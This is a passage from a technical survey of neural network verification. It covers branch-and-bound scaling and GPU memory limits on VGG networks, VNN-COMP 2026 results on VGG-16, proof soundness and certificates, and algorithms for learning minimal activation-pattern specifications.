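The difficulty therefore depends on how many splits each branch needs. The 208,000 subproblems that β-CROWN averaged on a small CIFAR-10 network would fill a balanced tree about 17 levels deep. A billion subproblems would fill about 29 levels, and 40 levels would take more than two trillion. The 14,860 unstable neurons would be manageable if the bounds resolved nearly every branch after 15 or 20 splits. Otherwise, faster hardware helps very little, because doubling the speed adds only one level to the tree that can be searched in the same time.

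The time limits are short by comparison. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-COMP caps each benchmark at six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes for each of 100 instances. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a verifier that works on up to 2,000 subproblems in parallel and stops after 60 or 300 seconds, and acknowledges that the time limit makes a complete method incomplete in practice. A single undecided subproblem prevents a proof, so the algorithm in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) returns "unknown" if any remain at the end.

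Improving the search helps, but the gains are small at this scale. Ren and colleagues reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems from two small-image datasets. In a balanced binary tree, each extra level roughly doubles the work, so a 30% saving offsets about half a level.

### Why the bounds don't fit in memory

VGG-19's parameters take only about 0.57 GB as 32-bit numbers. The bounds need far more. When a verifier carries a linear bound backwards, it must store one coefficient for every neuron in the layer it has reached. The first convolutional layer has 3,211,264 neurons, so 999 class margins require

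999 × 3,211,264 × 4 bytes ≈ 12.8 GB.

The largest GPU that Ladner and colleagues offered in the 2026 competition has 24 GB of memory. One matrix of this size fits, but the step from the second convolutional layer to the first has two, one on each side, which together take 25.7 GB. Bounding the 4,096 neurons of one fully connected layer takes about 53 GB for the lower bounds and as much again for the upper bounds.

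A verifier can get around this limit by carrying back margins in batches of 100, which takes about 1.3 GB, and repeating the calculation ten times. Batching reduces memory use, but the total amount of computation stays the same.

The hidden convolutional layers are a bigger problem because they have so many neurons to bound. Müller and colleagues report that standard GPU methods, which store full matrices, ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons. GPUPoly stores only the coefficients that can be nonzero. A convolutional neuron depends on a small window of the layer before it, and this window widens as the calculation moves backwards. In VGG-19, each convolution adds 2 to the window's width and each pooling layer doubles it. The table applies this rule to one set of 32-bit bounds carried back to the network's first convolutional layer.

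| Layer to be bounded | Neurons | First-layer neurons that each depends on | Full matrix | Windows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, second layer | 3,211,264 | 576 | 41 TB | 7.4 GB |
| Stage 3, first layer | 802,816 | 30,976 | 10 TB | 99 GB |
| Stage 4, first layer | 401,408 | 278,784 | 5.2 TB | 448 GB |
| Stage 5, last layer | 100,352 | up to 3,211,264 | 1.3 TB | up to 1.3 TB |

Sparse storage reduces memory by a factor of more than 5,000 in the second layer but saves very little in the last convolutional layer, where the window is wider than the image. GPUPoly can process these matrices in pieces that fit in memory. It also leaves out every neuron that simpler bounds have already shown to be stable. If only 0.1% of the neurons in each layer remained, each figure in the last column would shrink a thousandfold and the largest would be about 1.3 GB. But the first pass uses intervals,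 and if these are very loose, most neurons remain. GPUPoly also stores each coefficient as an interval to guard against rounding errors, which doubles the memory the coefficients need.

Branch and bound multiplies the memory needed again, because a GPU is efficient only when it handles many subproblems together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN take up most of this memory. A digit-recognition network had 1.5 MB of weights, but verifying it in batches of 4,096 subproblems took about 1.5 GB. For a CIFAR-100 network with 95 MB of weights, the slopes took more than 4 GB. One slope for each ReLU in VGG-19 would take 59 MB per subproblem, so 24 GB could hold the slopes for about 400 subproblems and nothing else. Storing slopes only for unstable neurons would take much less memory if few neurons were unstable.

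Adding GPUs saves only a limited amount of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the weights of wide, fully connected networks between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. In branch and bound, this saved almost no memory because each GPU still held a full set of slopes.

Methods that work forwards from the image are limited by memory instead. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) reports that linear bounds computed this way require storing two numbers for every pair of an input and a neuron in the largest layer. For VGG-19, with 150,528 inputs and 3.2 million neurons in that layer, this takes 3.9 TB. Star sets start with fewer directions if the input set is a line segment, but each unstable neuron adds one. Tran and colleagues calculated that 100 unstable neurons in VGG-19's first ReLU layer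 would produce a set of about 2.4 GB in double precision. If 0.1% of that layer were unstable, the set would take about 80 GB.

### What max-pooling adds

VGG-19's five pooling layers contain 1,530,368 units, and an exact method may have to consider up to four cases for each unit that the bounds leave undecided. If 0.1% of the units are undecided, the pooling layers alone could produce 4^1,530 combinations, the same number that 3,060 unstable ReLUs could produce.

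Just finding the undecided units can take a long time. Tran and colleagues estimated that computing exact ranges for a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about 10 hours, even if each linear program took only 0.01 seconds. Their method uses a quick estimate to rule out most candidates and solves linear programs only for the rest. Even so, the 5 pooling layers and 18 ReLU layers took most of the time in their VGG-19 experiment, while the convolutions took very little.

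An approximate method avoids the extra cases, but its bounds are looser. The pooling units compute maxima, and Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation cannot handle the maximum function exactly. Salman and colleagues point out that a common linear relaxation of max-pooling is not the tightest possible, whereas the triangle is the tightest for a single ReLU.

Benchmark results suggest that pooling makes networks much harder to verify. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight complete verifiers on 79 small-image networks at a radius of 0.012, using about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years. For digit networks with only ReLUs, at least one of the three GPU verifiers solved 2,308 of 2,500 instances. For digit networks that also had max-pooling, at least one solved 128 of 400. On CIFAR-10 networks with pooling, they found counterexamples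 for 64 of 100 instances and proved none. The ReLU-only and pooling groups contain different networks, so pooling may not account for the whole difference.

### What determines how many neurons are unstable

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that a neuron that is unstable over the whole input set may be stable within one branch of the search. The number of neurons a verifier treats as unstable also depends on how tight its bounds are. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU is truly stable is NP-hard. Its method uses CROWN to find neurons that are certainly stable and removes them before verification.

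Training has a very large effect. Salman and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to one hour per image on networks that all had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last column below gives the share of test images for which the solver found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

| Training | Radius | Error without attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 3.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 28.2% |
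| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 40.7% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.05 | 1.62% | 5.3% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 3.33% | 18.1% |
| On provable bounds | 0.1 | 4.09% | 0% |
| On provable bounds | 0.4 | 67.97% | 0% |

The three ordinary rows are for the same network, so the rise from 3.3% to 40.7% is due to the radius alone. Training on provable bounds made every query decidable, but at a radius of 0.4 the network misclassified two thirds of the unaltered images.

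GPUPoly's results show the same contrast on much larger networks. GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds at a radius of 1/500 on a residual network with 558,000 neurons that was trained on adversarial examples. On another network of the same design, trained to be provably robust, the median was 0.017 seconds at 8/255, a radius nearly 16 times larger. The second network had so few unstable neurons that GPUPoly could usually skip most of the calculation, but it classified only 37% of the test images correctly, compared with 82% for the first. The largest network, which had 967,000 neurons and was also trained to be provably robust, took 0.035 seconds, while an ordinarily trained digit network with 88,000 neurons took 0.27 seconds.

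*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) isolates the role of unstable neurons by comparing digit networks trained in the same way except for a penalty on instability. In one comparison, the penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of what it was without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point. When accuracy fell by less than half a point, the speedup was 4 to 13 times, and on CIFAR it was only 1.6 to 3.7 times. Changing a network after training can also help. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, set as many weights as they could to zero while preserving the network's answers on a validation set. On digit networks, a verifier could then prove up to 76 times as many specifications. In either case, the proof applies only to the new network, not the original.

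Verification also gets harder as more pixels may change. On a digit network, Tran and colleagues' approximate method took 749 seconds when an average of 15 pixels could darken, and 2,462 seconds when 25 could. With 25 pixels but a third of the range for each, it took 103 seconds. *FocusBranch* (2026) covers attacks that can choose which few pixels to change. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, it verified 99.8% of the candidate instances for three pixels and 98.8% for four. Over all its tests, which went up to six pixels, it verified 87.8%.

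For VGG-19, Tran and colleagues' exact method took 234 seconds to prove one specification on the short line segment that starts halfway to the adversarial bell pepper. Doubling the segment's length increased the time to 1,770 seconds.

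## What verifiers have proved about VGG-16

VGG-16 was far easier to verify with the same method. On line segments built in the same way, the exact method of Tran and colleagues took 64 to 68 seconds each and proved every specification, including one that began 98.999% of the way to the adversarial bell pepper. The approximate method took about 60 seconds, so the exact method must have done almost no splitting. On 20 bell pepper photographs, the approximate method proved 85% of the VGG-16 specifications at 96%, 97% and 98% of the way. These experiments ran on a desktop computer in 2020.

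Those sets still had only one free number. Since 2022 the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, has included VGG-16 queries in which many more of the input values can change. These queries are the best public evidence of what verifiers can do with a network of this size.

### The 18 queries

Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the VGG-16 benchmark to test verifiers on a larger network than usual. It consists of 18 specifications and one network, which has 138 million parameters. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) list the network's size as 13.6 million neurons in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. The layer sizes give 13,555,712 ReLUs, 91% of the number in VGG-19.

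Each specification lets some of the colour values in one photograph vary, and a random seed determined which ones. The smallest query varies one value, and Ladner and colleagues describe the largest as varying all 150,528 "pixels". These are colour values, since a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels with three values each. The 2022 overview gives a lower maximum of about 95,000 values, or 63% of the input. The benchmark's name includes the year 2022, so the queries may be the same ones described differently, or Bak may have enlarged some of them.

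The time limits for the 18 queries add up to six hours, an average of 20 minutes each.

A query with one free value is easy because that value can affect only a small part of the network. In the first convolutional layer, it reaches 3 × 3 positions in each of 64 filters, or 576 neurons. In the second, it reaches 5 × 5 positions, or 1,600 neurons. Each later convolution widens the affected square by 2 positions, and each pooling layer roughly halves its width. Across all layers, including the fully connected ones, the value can affect at most 418,688 ReLUs, about 3% of the total. The other 13 million have constant inputs and need no relaxation or splitting.

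Memory also depends on the number of free values. Linear bounds carried forwards from the image take 3.9 TB when all 150,528 values are free and about 26 MB when only one is.

### From 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Bak's own verifier, nnenum, could analyse VGG-16 only with borrowed code that turns each max-pooling layer into several ReLU layers. VGG-16 was in the extended track in 2025, according to the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. That track is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams vote to include. By 2026 VGG-16 was in the regular track, and 4 of the 13 tools solved at least one of its 18 queries. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. No tool found a counterexample. The entries for nnenum, NNV and ACT also listed VGG-16, but those tools solved none of its queries.

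The table gives the times in seconds, with the queries numbered from 1.

| Query | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | mostly 9–13 | 35–36 | 35–43 | 46–50 |
| 13 | 14 | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| 14 | 17 | 36 | 49 | 53 |
| 15 | 26 | 36 | 59 | 63 |
| 16 | 1,102 | 1,059 | no answer | no answer |
| 17 | 1,051 | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| 18 | 1,103 | no answer | no answer | no answer |

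The times hardly vary over the first 12 queries, so most of the work must be the same for all of them, such as loading the network and computing one set of bounds. NeuralSAT proved the first 15 even though its developers don't tune it for individual benchmarks, which suggests that current tools can routinely prove these queries.

The jump from 26 seconds to more than 1,000 is harder to interpret. It looks more like the result of one long, fixed calculation (for example, bounding the hidden layers in batches small enough for the GPU) than of a search. Search times usually differ a great deal between queries, and these four times are within 5% of one another. If each query had the average limit of 1,200 seconds, α,β-CROWN finished the last three proofs with 97 to 149 seconds to spare.

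SuperSimple, a baseline from RWTH Aachen University in the 2026 competition, might have shown whether the VGG-16 queries need search. It looks for counterexamples with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits, so any query it solves needs no search. It solved none of the VGG-16 queries, but it may have been too slow, because it ran on a machine without a GPU, while all four successful tools had one.

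### What the proofs cover

A local robustness result is hard to interpret without its radius. Ladner and colleagues' description of the benchmark gives neither the radius nor the number of free values for each query, which are set in the specification files. Attacks still give a rough upper limit on the radius of the largest queries. In the PGD experiments described earlier, a VGG-family network had almost no accuracy left at a radius of 0.01. If the benchmark uses an ordinarily trained VGG-16, a specification that frees every value at that radius would almost certainly be false. Since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications, the radius of the largest ones is very probably below 0.01, which is smaller than the customary 4/255.

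The radius could be very small. An ordinary digital image stores each value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If the radius is smaller than one step, a proof about the ball around a stored photograph would still be correct and cover infinitely many inputs, but the photograph itself would be the only one that a standard file could represent.

The smallest queries each cover one colour value chosen in advance, but an attacker could choose any value in the photograph. Ruling out every single-value attack would take 150,528 proofs per photograph, or about 16 days at 9.2 seconds per proof.

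Even so, these results contradict a strong reading of the remark by Geng and colleagues that verification at this scale is "currently impossible". Four tools have proved specifications about VGG-16, which has 91% as many ReLUs as VGG-19, and Tran and colleagues had already proved some about VGG-19. The competition has no VGG-19 benchmark, so the time such queries would take has to be estimated. VGG-19 needs about 19.6 billion multiplications per image, compared with 15.5 billion for VGG-16. If verification time grows in proportion, the slowest VGG-16 query would take about 23 minutes on VGG-19. This estimate is optimistic, because VGG-19's three extra layers also loosen the bounds.

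Size alone therefore doesn't prevent a proof. The remark still fairly describes the specifications that Geng and colleagues wanted to verify. An activation pattern doesn't keep the image close to any particular photograph, so it lets the early layers' activations vary far more than a tiny ball around one photograph does. None of the 18 queries uses an activation pattern as its specification.

### Smaller networks, harder queries

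The competition's other image benchmarks show how weakly difficulty follows size. Each cell below gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 15 + 0 | 15 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 + 33 | 125 + 33 | 104 + 33 | 88 + 31 | 0 + 33 |
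| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 + 38 | 139 + 39 | 100 + 36 | 75 + 35 | 0 + 35 |
| Certified training | 60 | 27 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 16 + 4 | 6 + 10 | 0 + 11 |

VGG-16 has about 47 times as many ReLUs as the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks, which has 286,820. Yet α,β-CROWN decided every VGG-16 query and left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries undecided. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet queries use a radius of 1/255, allow every input value to change, and have a time limit of 100 seconds each.

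Part of the difference comes from how the benchmarks' proposers selected the queries. They removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, so each remaining proof needs a tighter method. SuperSimple found all 33 CIFAR-100 counterexamples that the best tools found, but proved nothing, even with α-CROWN. This suggests the CIFAR-100 proofs did need splitting, although the lack of a GPU may again have contributed.

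How the networks were trained accounts for another part. Before the 2022 competition, the α,β-CROWN team tried several ways of training them. Training only on provable bounds gave low accuracy and queries so easy that interval bounds could settle them, while training only on adversarial examples gave networks the team could not verify. The team chose a mixture of the two, with 95% or 99% of the weight on provable bounds. One of the resulting CIFAR-100 networks had 54.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.4% under a PGD attack, and plain CROWN could prove robustness for 29.1% of images.

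The benchmark on certified training, new in 2026, is deliberately hard. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. For each network, Kaulen then chose four queries that had taken less than 100 seconds, three that had taken longer and three that had timed out. The low scores in the table reflect this selection, so the 5% timeout rate is a better guide to how α,β-CROWN performs on these networks overall.

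Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images and were tested at a radius of 2/255, but timeouts leave it unclear which is more robust. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0% of the images on the narrower network and left 6.6% undecided, while on the wider one it proved 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one.

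### What a verdict is worth

The competition does not directly check a reported proof, but accepts it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On VGG-16, four programs gave the same result for the first 15 queries, and two did for the sixteenth. Only α,β-CROWN reported the last two proofs.

Two other entries show how little we can learn from the scores in such cases. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 queries on two small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It took about a second on each of the first 95, including about 40 that no other tool solved. The proofs may be right, but the benchmark's proposers acknowledge that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most of the images with known counterexamples. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its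 "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. It still earned points for 204 of them and received only two penalties.

Tests with known answers give better evidence. One benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT answered all 100 correctly. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench with counterexamples that attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find, so it should expose a tool that reports a proof merely because its attacks failed.

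| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The organisers also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples, so a penalty doesn't necessarily mean a false proof. NeuralSAT's largest group of penalties, 86 on a text-classification benchmark, seems to be for missing or invalid counterexamples, because its 573 accepted counterexamples and 86 penalties add up to 659, just under the 662 specifications that the best tools showed to be false. SoundnessBench can't reveal mistakes in the code that handles VGG-16's max-pooling layers, because none of the benchmark's networks contain max-pooling.

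### Rounding and tolerances

Rounding can make even a bug-free verifier report a false proof. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. A 32-bit operation can introduce a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A neuron in VGG-16's first fully connected layer adds up 25,088 products, so in the worst case the error reaches about 0.15% of the sum of their absolute values. A proof has to allow for this worst case, even though real errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel.

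Rounding is unlikely to reverse a result if the proved bound is far from zero, which means the right class wins by a wide margin. The competition's tables record the verdict and the time but not the margin, so readers can't tell from them which VGG-16 proofs are safe from rounding errors.

Some tools guard against rounding errors directly. GPUPoly, for example, stores each coefficient as an interval. PyRAT's developers also promise floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they limited that promise to CPU calculations. PyRAT ran on a CPU-only machine in 2025 and on a machine with a GPU in 2026, so its recent VGG-16 proofs may lack that protection.

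Rounding also affects counterexamples. Until 2026 the competition accepted inputs that were outside the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so a true claim could appear to have a counterexample. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input lies between 0 and 1, and the claim is that the output stays below 1.00005. The claim is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input of 1.0001 would count as a counterexample. The organisers could then have marked both a proof of the claim and a counterexample to it as correct.

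The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. The organisers run the network in one fixed software environment and accept a violation in full only if the output breaks the condition exactly. If the output breaks the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but the result can't be used to penalise another tool's proof.

### Proofs that another program can check

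Vibecheck makes independent checks more important. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, had Claude Code write it, mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. It came second in both tracks in 2026, scoring 2,278.6 points in the regular track to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 regular queries without a penalty. That is a strong record for a program developed in two months, but penalties could reflect only errors that another tool or a known answer could expose.

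A verifier could avoid the problem by producing a certificate along with its verdict. For the small network used earlier to illustrate branch and bound, the certificate for the case where both neurons are on is simply the two multipliers that raised the lower bound to 0. Finding the multipliers may take a long optimisation, but they can be checked in one line of arithmetic. A certificate for a whole query would list the cases, show that they cover the input set, and give the multipliers for each case. A short program could then check it in exact arithmetic, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.

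For VGG-16 the certificate would be large, because the proof of each case relies on bounds for the hidden neurons and each bound needs its own justification. Carrying one bound back through the network takes about 15.5 billion multiplications, and exact fractions are much slower to multiply than floating-point numbers. Queries with one free value would need the least work, since 97% of the neurons are constant in them. Ladner and colleagues name proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition, which did not require them in 2026.

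## Learning activation-pattern specifications on small networks

A specification for a whole class needs an input set that contains most images of the class, and balls around known images are too small for that. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has pixel values from 0 to 1. Geng, Le and colleagues found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023) that any two MNIST images of the same digit are much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. A verifier could prove robustness around every training image and still prove nothing about a new one, since even balls of radius 0.2 contain none of the test images. Larger balls contain adversarial examples, as the handwritten 1 described earlier showed.

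Writing down a better set by hand would require defining a 1 in pixels, and people use machine learning because they can't do that. Geng and colleagues instead took the set from the trained network. Two images of a 1 can differ greatly in pixels and still switch mostly the same hidden neurons on and off.

### From votes to a pattern

An activation pattern marks each hidden neuron as on, off or free. An image fits the pattern if every neuron marked "on" has a positive output and every neuron marked "off" has an output of 0. Free neurons can have either output. The pattern's region is the set of all inputs that fit it, including any that look like noise to a person.

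In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) had already used such patterns as specifications and proved them with Reluplex. They looked for minimal patterns, meaning that the result no longer holds if any one neuron is left free. They also showed that the inputs matching a pattern form a convex region if the pattern fixes every neuron that feeds into the ones it fixes. Such regions are easy to describe but often tiny. A pattern that fixes every neuron may fit only the image it came from and a few near copies.

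Geng and colleagues wanted one pattern per class that would fit a large share of the class's images. For each neuron, they calculated the share of the class's training images that switch it on and compared that share with a threshold δ. The neuron must be on if the share is at least δ, must be off if the share is at most 1 − δ, and is free otherwise. The threshold must be above 0.5, because otherwise some neurons could qualify as both on and off.

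At δ = 1, the pattern includes a neuron only if its state is the same for every image used to learn the pattern, so there are few requirements and the region is large. Lowering δ adds requirements and shrinks the region. The table gives the number of MNIST test images that fit each pattern.

| δ | 0s that fit the pattern for 0 (of 980) | Other digits that fit it | 1s that fit the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Other digits that fit it |
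|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 20 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 1 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 0 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 0 | 126 | 0 |

The 0.99 threshold applies to each neuron separately, so fewer than 99% of the images may fit the whole pattern. The pattern for 0 at this threshold has about 750 requirements. If each one independently excluded a random 1% of images, only about 0.05% would fit. But 79% fit, so either most of the requirements must hold for more than 99% of the images, or the exceptions must fall largely on the same unusual images.

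Removing a pattern's requirements on some neurons makes it coarser, and adding requirements makes it more refined. A coarser pattern's region contains the regions of all its refinements, so a proof for the coarser pattern covers them too. A counterexample to a refined pattern also refutes every coarser one.

### Three properties to prove

Non-ambiguity means that no input fits the patterns of two different classes. It holds automatically if some neuron must be on in one pattern and off in the other. If there is no such neuron, a verifier has to prove non-ambiguity.

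Robustness over the whole pattern is the local robustness condition with the ball removed:

for every x that fits the pattern for class c, and every class k other than c, F_c(x) − F_k(x) > 0.

The weakest form of robustness requires the same inequalities only for inputs that fit the pattern and lie within ε of a given image.

If robustness holds over the whole pattern for each of two classes, non-ambiguity holds too, because an input that fitted both patterns would need each class's score to be higher than the other's. Non-ambiguity doesn't imply robustness, since two patterns can be disjoint even if one contains inputs that the network assigns to the other class or to a third.

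All three properties concern the network's answer, which may be wrong. If someone alters a picture of a 7 until the network classifies it as a 1, the altered picture may fit the pattern for 1 without violating any of the properties. In the table above, one test image of a digit other than 0 fits the pattern for 0 at δ = 0.99. If that pattern is a true specification, the network misclassifies the image as a 0.

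Geng and colleagues checked these properties with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They replaced h = max(0, z) with h = z and z ≥ 0 to require a neuron to be on, and with h = 0 and z ≤ 0 to require it to be off. Each requirement helps the verifier by shrinking the input set and leaving one fewer neuron to split.

On MNIST with δ = 0.99, they proved non-ambiguity for every pair of digits. At δ = 1, they could construct an input for any pair of digits that fitted both patterns, so at most one of the ten patterns can be a true specification.

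They also took the handwritten 1 that has an adversarial example at distance 0.2 and used Marabou to try to rule out each of the nine other digits. The network has four layers of 256 neurons.

| Input set | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Ball and pattern, δ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ball and pattern, δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole pattern, δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

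The last row shows the strongest result in the 2023 paper. The network provably classifies every possible input that fits the pattern as a 1, and 84% of the test images of a 1 fit the pattern.

Geng and colleagues took seven images from the 2021 competition, each with known counterexamples in the ball around it. After they added the patterns for δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all seven robust at a radius of 0.05 and six of them at 0.3. For the seventh, which the network classifies as a 9, Marabou found an input within the 0.3 radius that fits the pattern for 9 but is classified as a 4. This input shows that the pattern for 9 is not a specification, even though the patterns for 4 and 9 don't overlap.

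On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 2,568 ReLUs, the patterns helped less. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual one, Marabou succeeded on none of seven images with δ = 0.99, on two with δ = 0.95 and on three with δ = 0.9. These queries ruled out only one wrong class per image, so the proofs are much weaker than the MNIST ones.

### Coarsen and what "minimal" means

A pattern chosen by vote includes every neuron on which the images agree, whether or not the proof needs it. In the 2025 version of *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues look for patterns without unnecessary requirements, since each one they remove can only enlarge the region. Their most direct algorithm, Coarsen, works as follows:

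1. Ask the verifier whether the starting pattern is a specification. If it isn't, stop.
2. Free one required neuron and ask again.
3. If the verifier finds a proof, leave the neuron free. If it doesn't, restore the requirement.
4. Continue until every required neuron has had its turn.

Apart from the initial check, this takes at most |N| calls to the verifier, where |N| is the number of hidden neurons.

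An example network from Gopinath and colleagues, with four hidden neurons, shows how the search can go. Let hᵢ be the output of neuron i. Neuron 1 receives x₁ − x₂, neuron 2 receives x₁ + x₂, neuron 3 receives 0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂, and neuron 4 receives −0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂. The network chooses class 1 if h₃ is greater than h₄, and class 2 if it is smaller. The input (1, −1) belongs to class 1 and produces the pattern ⟨on, off, on, off⟩. Suppose this is the starting pattern for class 1, and let * mark a free neuron.

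| Neuron freed | Pattern tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨*, off, on, off⟩ | proved, since h₃ > 0 and h₄ = 0 |
| 2 | ⟨*, *, on, off⟩ | proved for the same reason |
| 3 | ⟨*, *, *, off⟩ | fails at (0, 0), where h₃ = h₄ = 0 |
| 4 | ⟨*, *, on, *⟩ | proved, since neuron 4 is always off when neuron 3 is on |

Coarsen restores neuron 3 after the third test and ends with a single requirement, ⟨*, *, on, *⟩. In the last row, neuron 3 can be on only if 0.5h₁ is greater than 0.2h₂, which makes the input of neuron 4 negative.

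Trying the neurons in the opposite order gives a different result. Coarsen can free neuron 4 and then neuron 3, because when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, h₃ is 0.5h₁ and h₄ is 0. It must keep the requirements on neurons 2 and 1, because freeing neuron 2 would admit the point (0.55, 0.45), which the network assigns to class 2, and freeing neuron 1 would admit the tie at (0, 0). The resulting pattern, ⟨on, off, *, *⟩, has two requirements.

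Both patterns are minimal, since neither still works if any requirement is removed, but one is twice as long as the other. The longer pattern, ⟨on, off, *, *⟩, also covers fewer inputs, all of which fit the shorter one, ⟨*, *, on, *⟩. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "minimal" in the related problem of using a verifier to help find the smallest part of a network that reproduces its behaviour. A locally minimal solution fails if any single element is removed, but might still work if two are removed together. A subset-minimal solution fails if any group of elements is removed. A cardinally minimal solution has the fewest elements of any solution.

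With an exact verifier, Coarsen guarantees subset minimality in a single pass. It restores a neuron only when the verifier finds a counterexample that meets all the other requirements in place at that point. Freeing more neurons later only enlarges the region, so the counterexample remains in it and the neuron is still necessary. In the problem that Hadad and colleagues study, removing more elements can restore a property that an earlier removal broke, so one pass isn't enough in general.

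*Learning Minimal NAP Specifications for Neural Network Verification* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the same work, defined the goal as the pattern with the fewest required neurons and stated that Coarsen finds it. The order-dependent two-neuron example shows that Coarsen can miss this pattern. The 2025 version corrects the definition and notes that "minimal" refers to the order from coarse to refined. The preprint's Refine algorithm does find the smallest pattern by testing all combinations of required neurons in order of size, but it may need 2^|N| − 1 calls.

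### Searching with fewer calls

StochCoarsen frees many neurons at once. In every round, it keeps each required neuron with probability θ, frees the rest, and calls the verifier. If the new pattern is a specification, StochCoarsen continues from that pattern; otherwise, it draws another sample.

The choice of θ is a compromise. A low value frees many neurons but usually removes something necessary. Suppose that a specification with s neurons exists. A sample keeps all of them with probability θ to the power s, and Geng and colleagues set θ = e^(−1/s) so that this equals 1/e, or about 37%. On average, then, one sample in 2.7 succeeds, and each success removes about a fraction 1/s of the surplus neurons. Starting from n required neurons, the expected number of calls is at most

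e · s · ln n + s + 1,

which is on the order of s·log |N|. Nobody knows s in advance, so the algorithm adjusts θ as it runs. After a success it lowers θ to free more neurons the next time, and after a failure it raises θ.

This bound is lower than Coarsen's only when s is small compared with n. For the digit 0, Coarsen started with 751 neurons and ended with 480. For these numbers the formula gives about 9,100 calls, twelve times as many as Coarsen made, but in practice StochCoarsen stopped after 33 calls. It can need fewer calls than its bound partly because the proof counts a sample as successful only if it keeps one particular set of s neurons, whereas several sets may be sufficient. In the four-neuron network, with s = 1, the formula is based on a success rate of 37%, but the true rate is 45%, because a sample also succeeds if it loses neuron 3 and keeps neurons 1 and 2.

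OptAdvPrune can produce an estimate without calling the verifier. It attacks training images of the class, using PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the answer. For each adversarial image, it lists every required neuron whose state differs from the class pattern. It keeps the listed neurons and frees the others.

The method is meant to find "essential" neurons, which appear in at least one minimal pattern. If a neuron belongs to a minimal pattern, dropping the requirement on it must allow a counterexample that meets all the pattern's other requirements but not that one. If an attack finds this counterexample, the method adds the neuron to its list. Geng and colleagues therefore describe the list as an upper bound on the essential neurons.

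That would be true if the attacks found a suitable counterexample for every essential neuron. But these counterexamples can be anywhere in the input space, and attacks search only near real images, so the list may omit some essential neurons. It may also be too long, because an adversarial image whose activations differ on 50 neurons adds all 50, even if one would be enough to exclude it.

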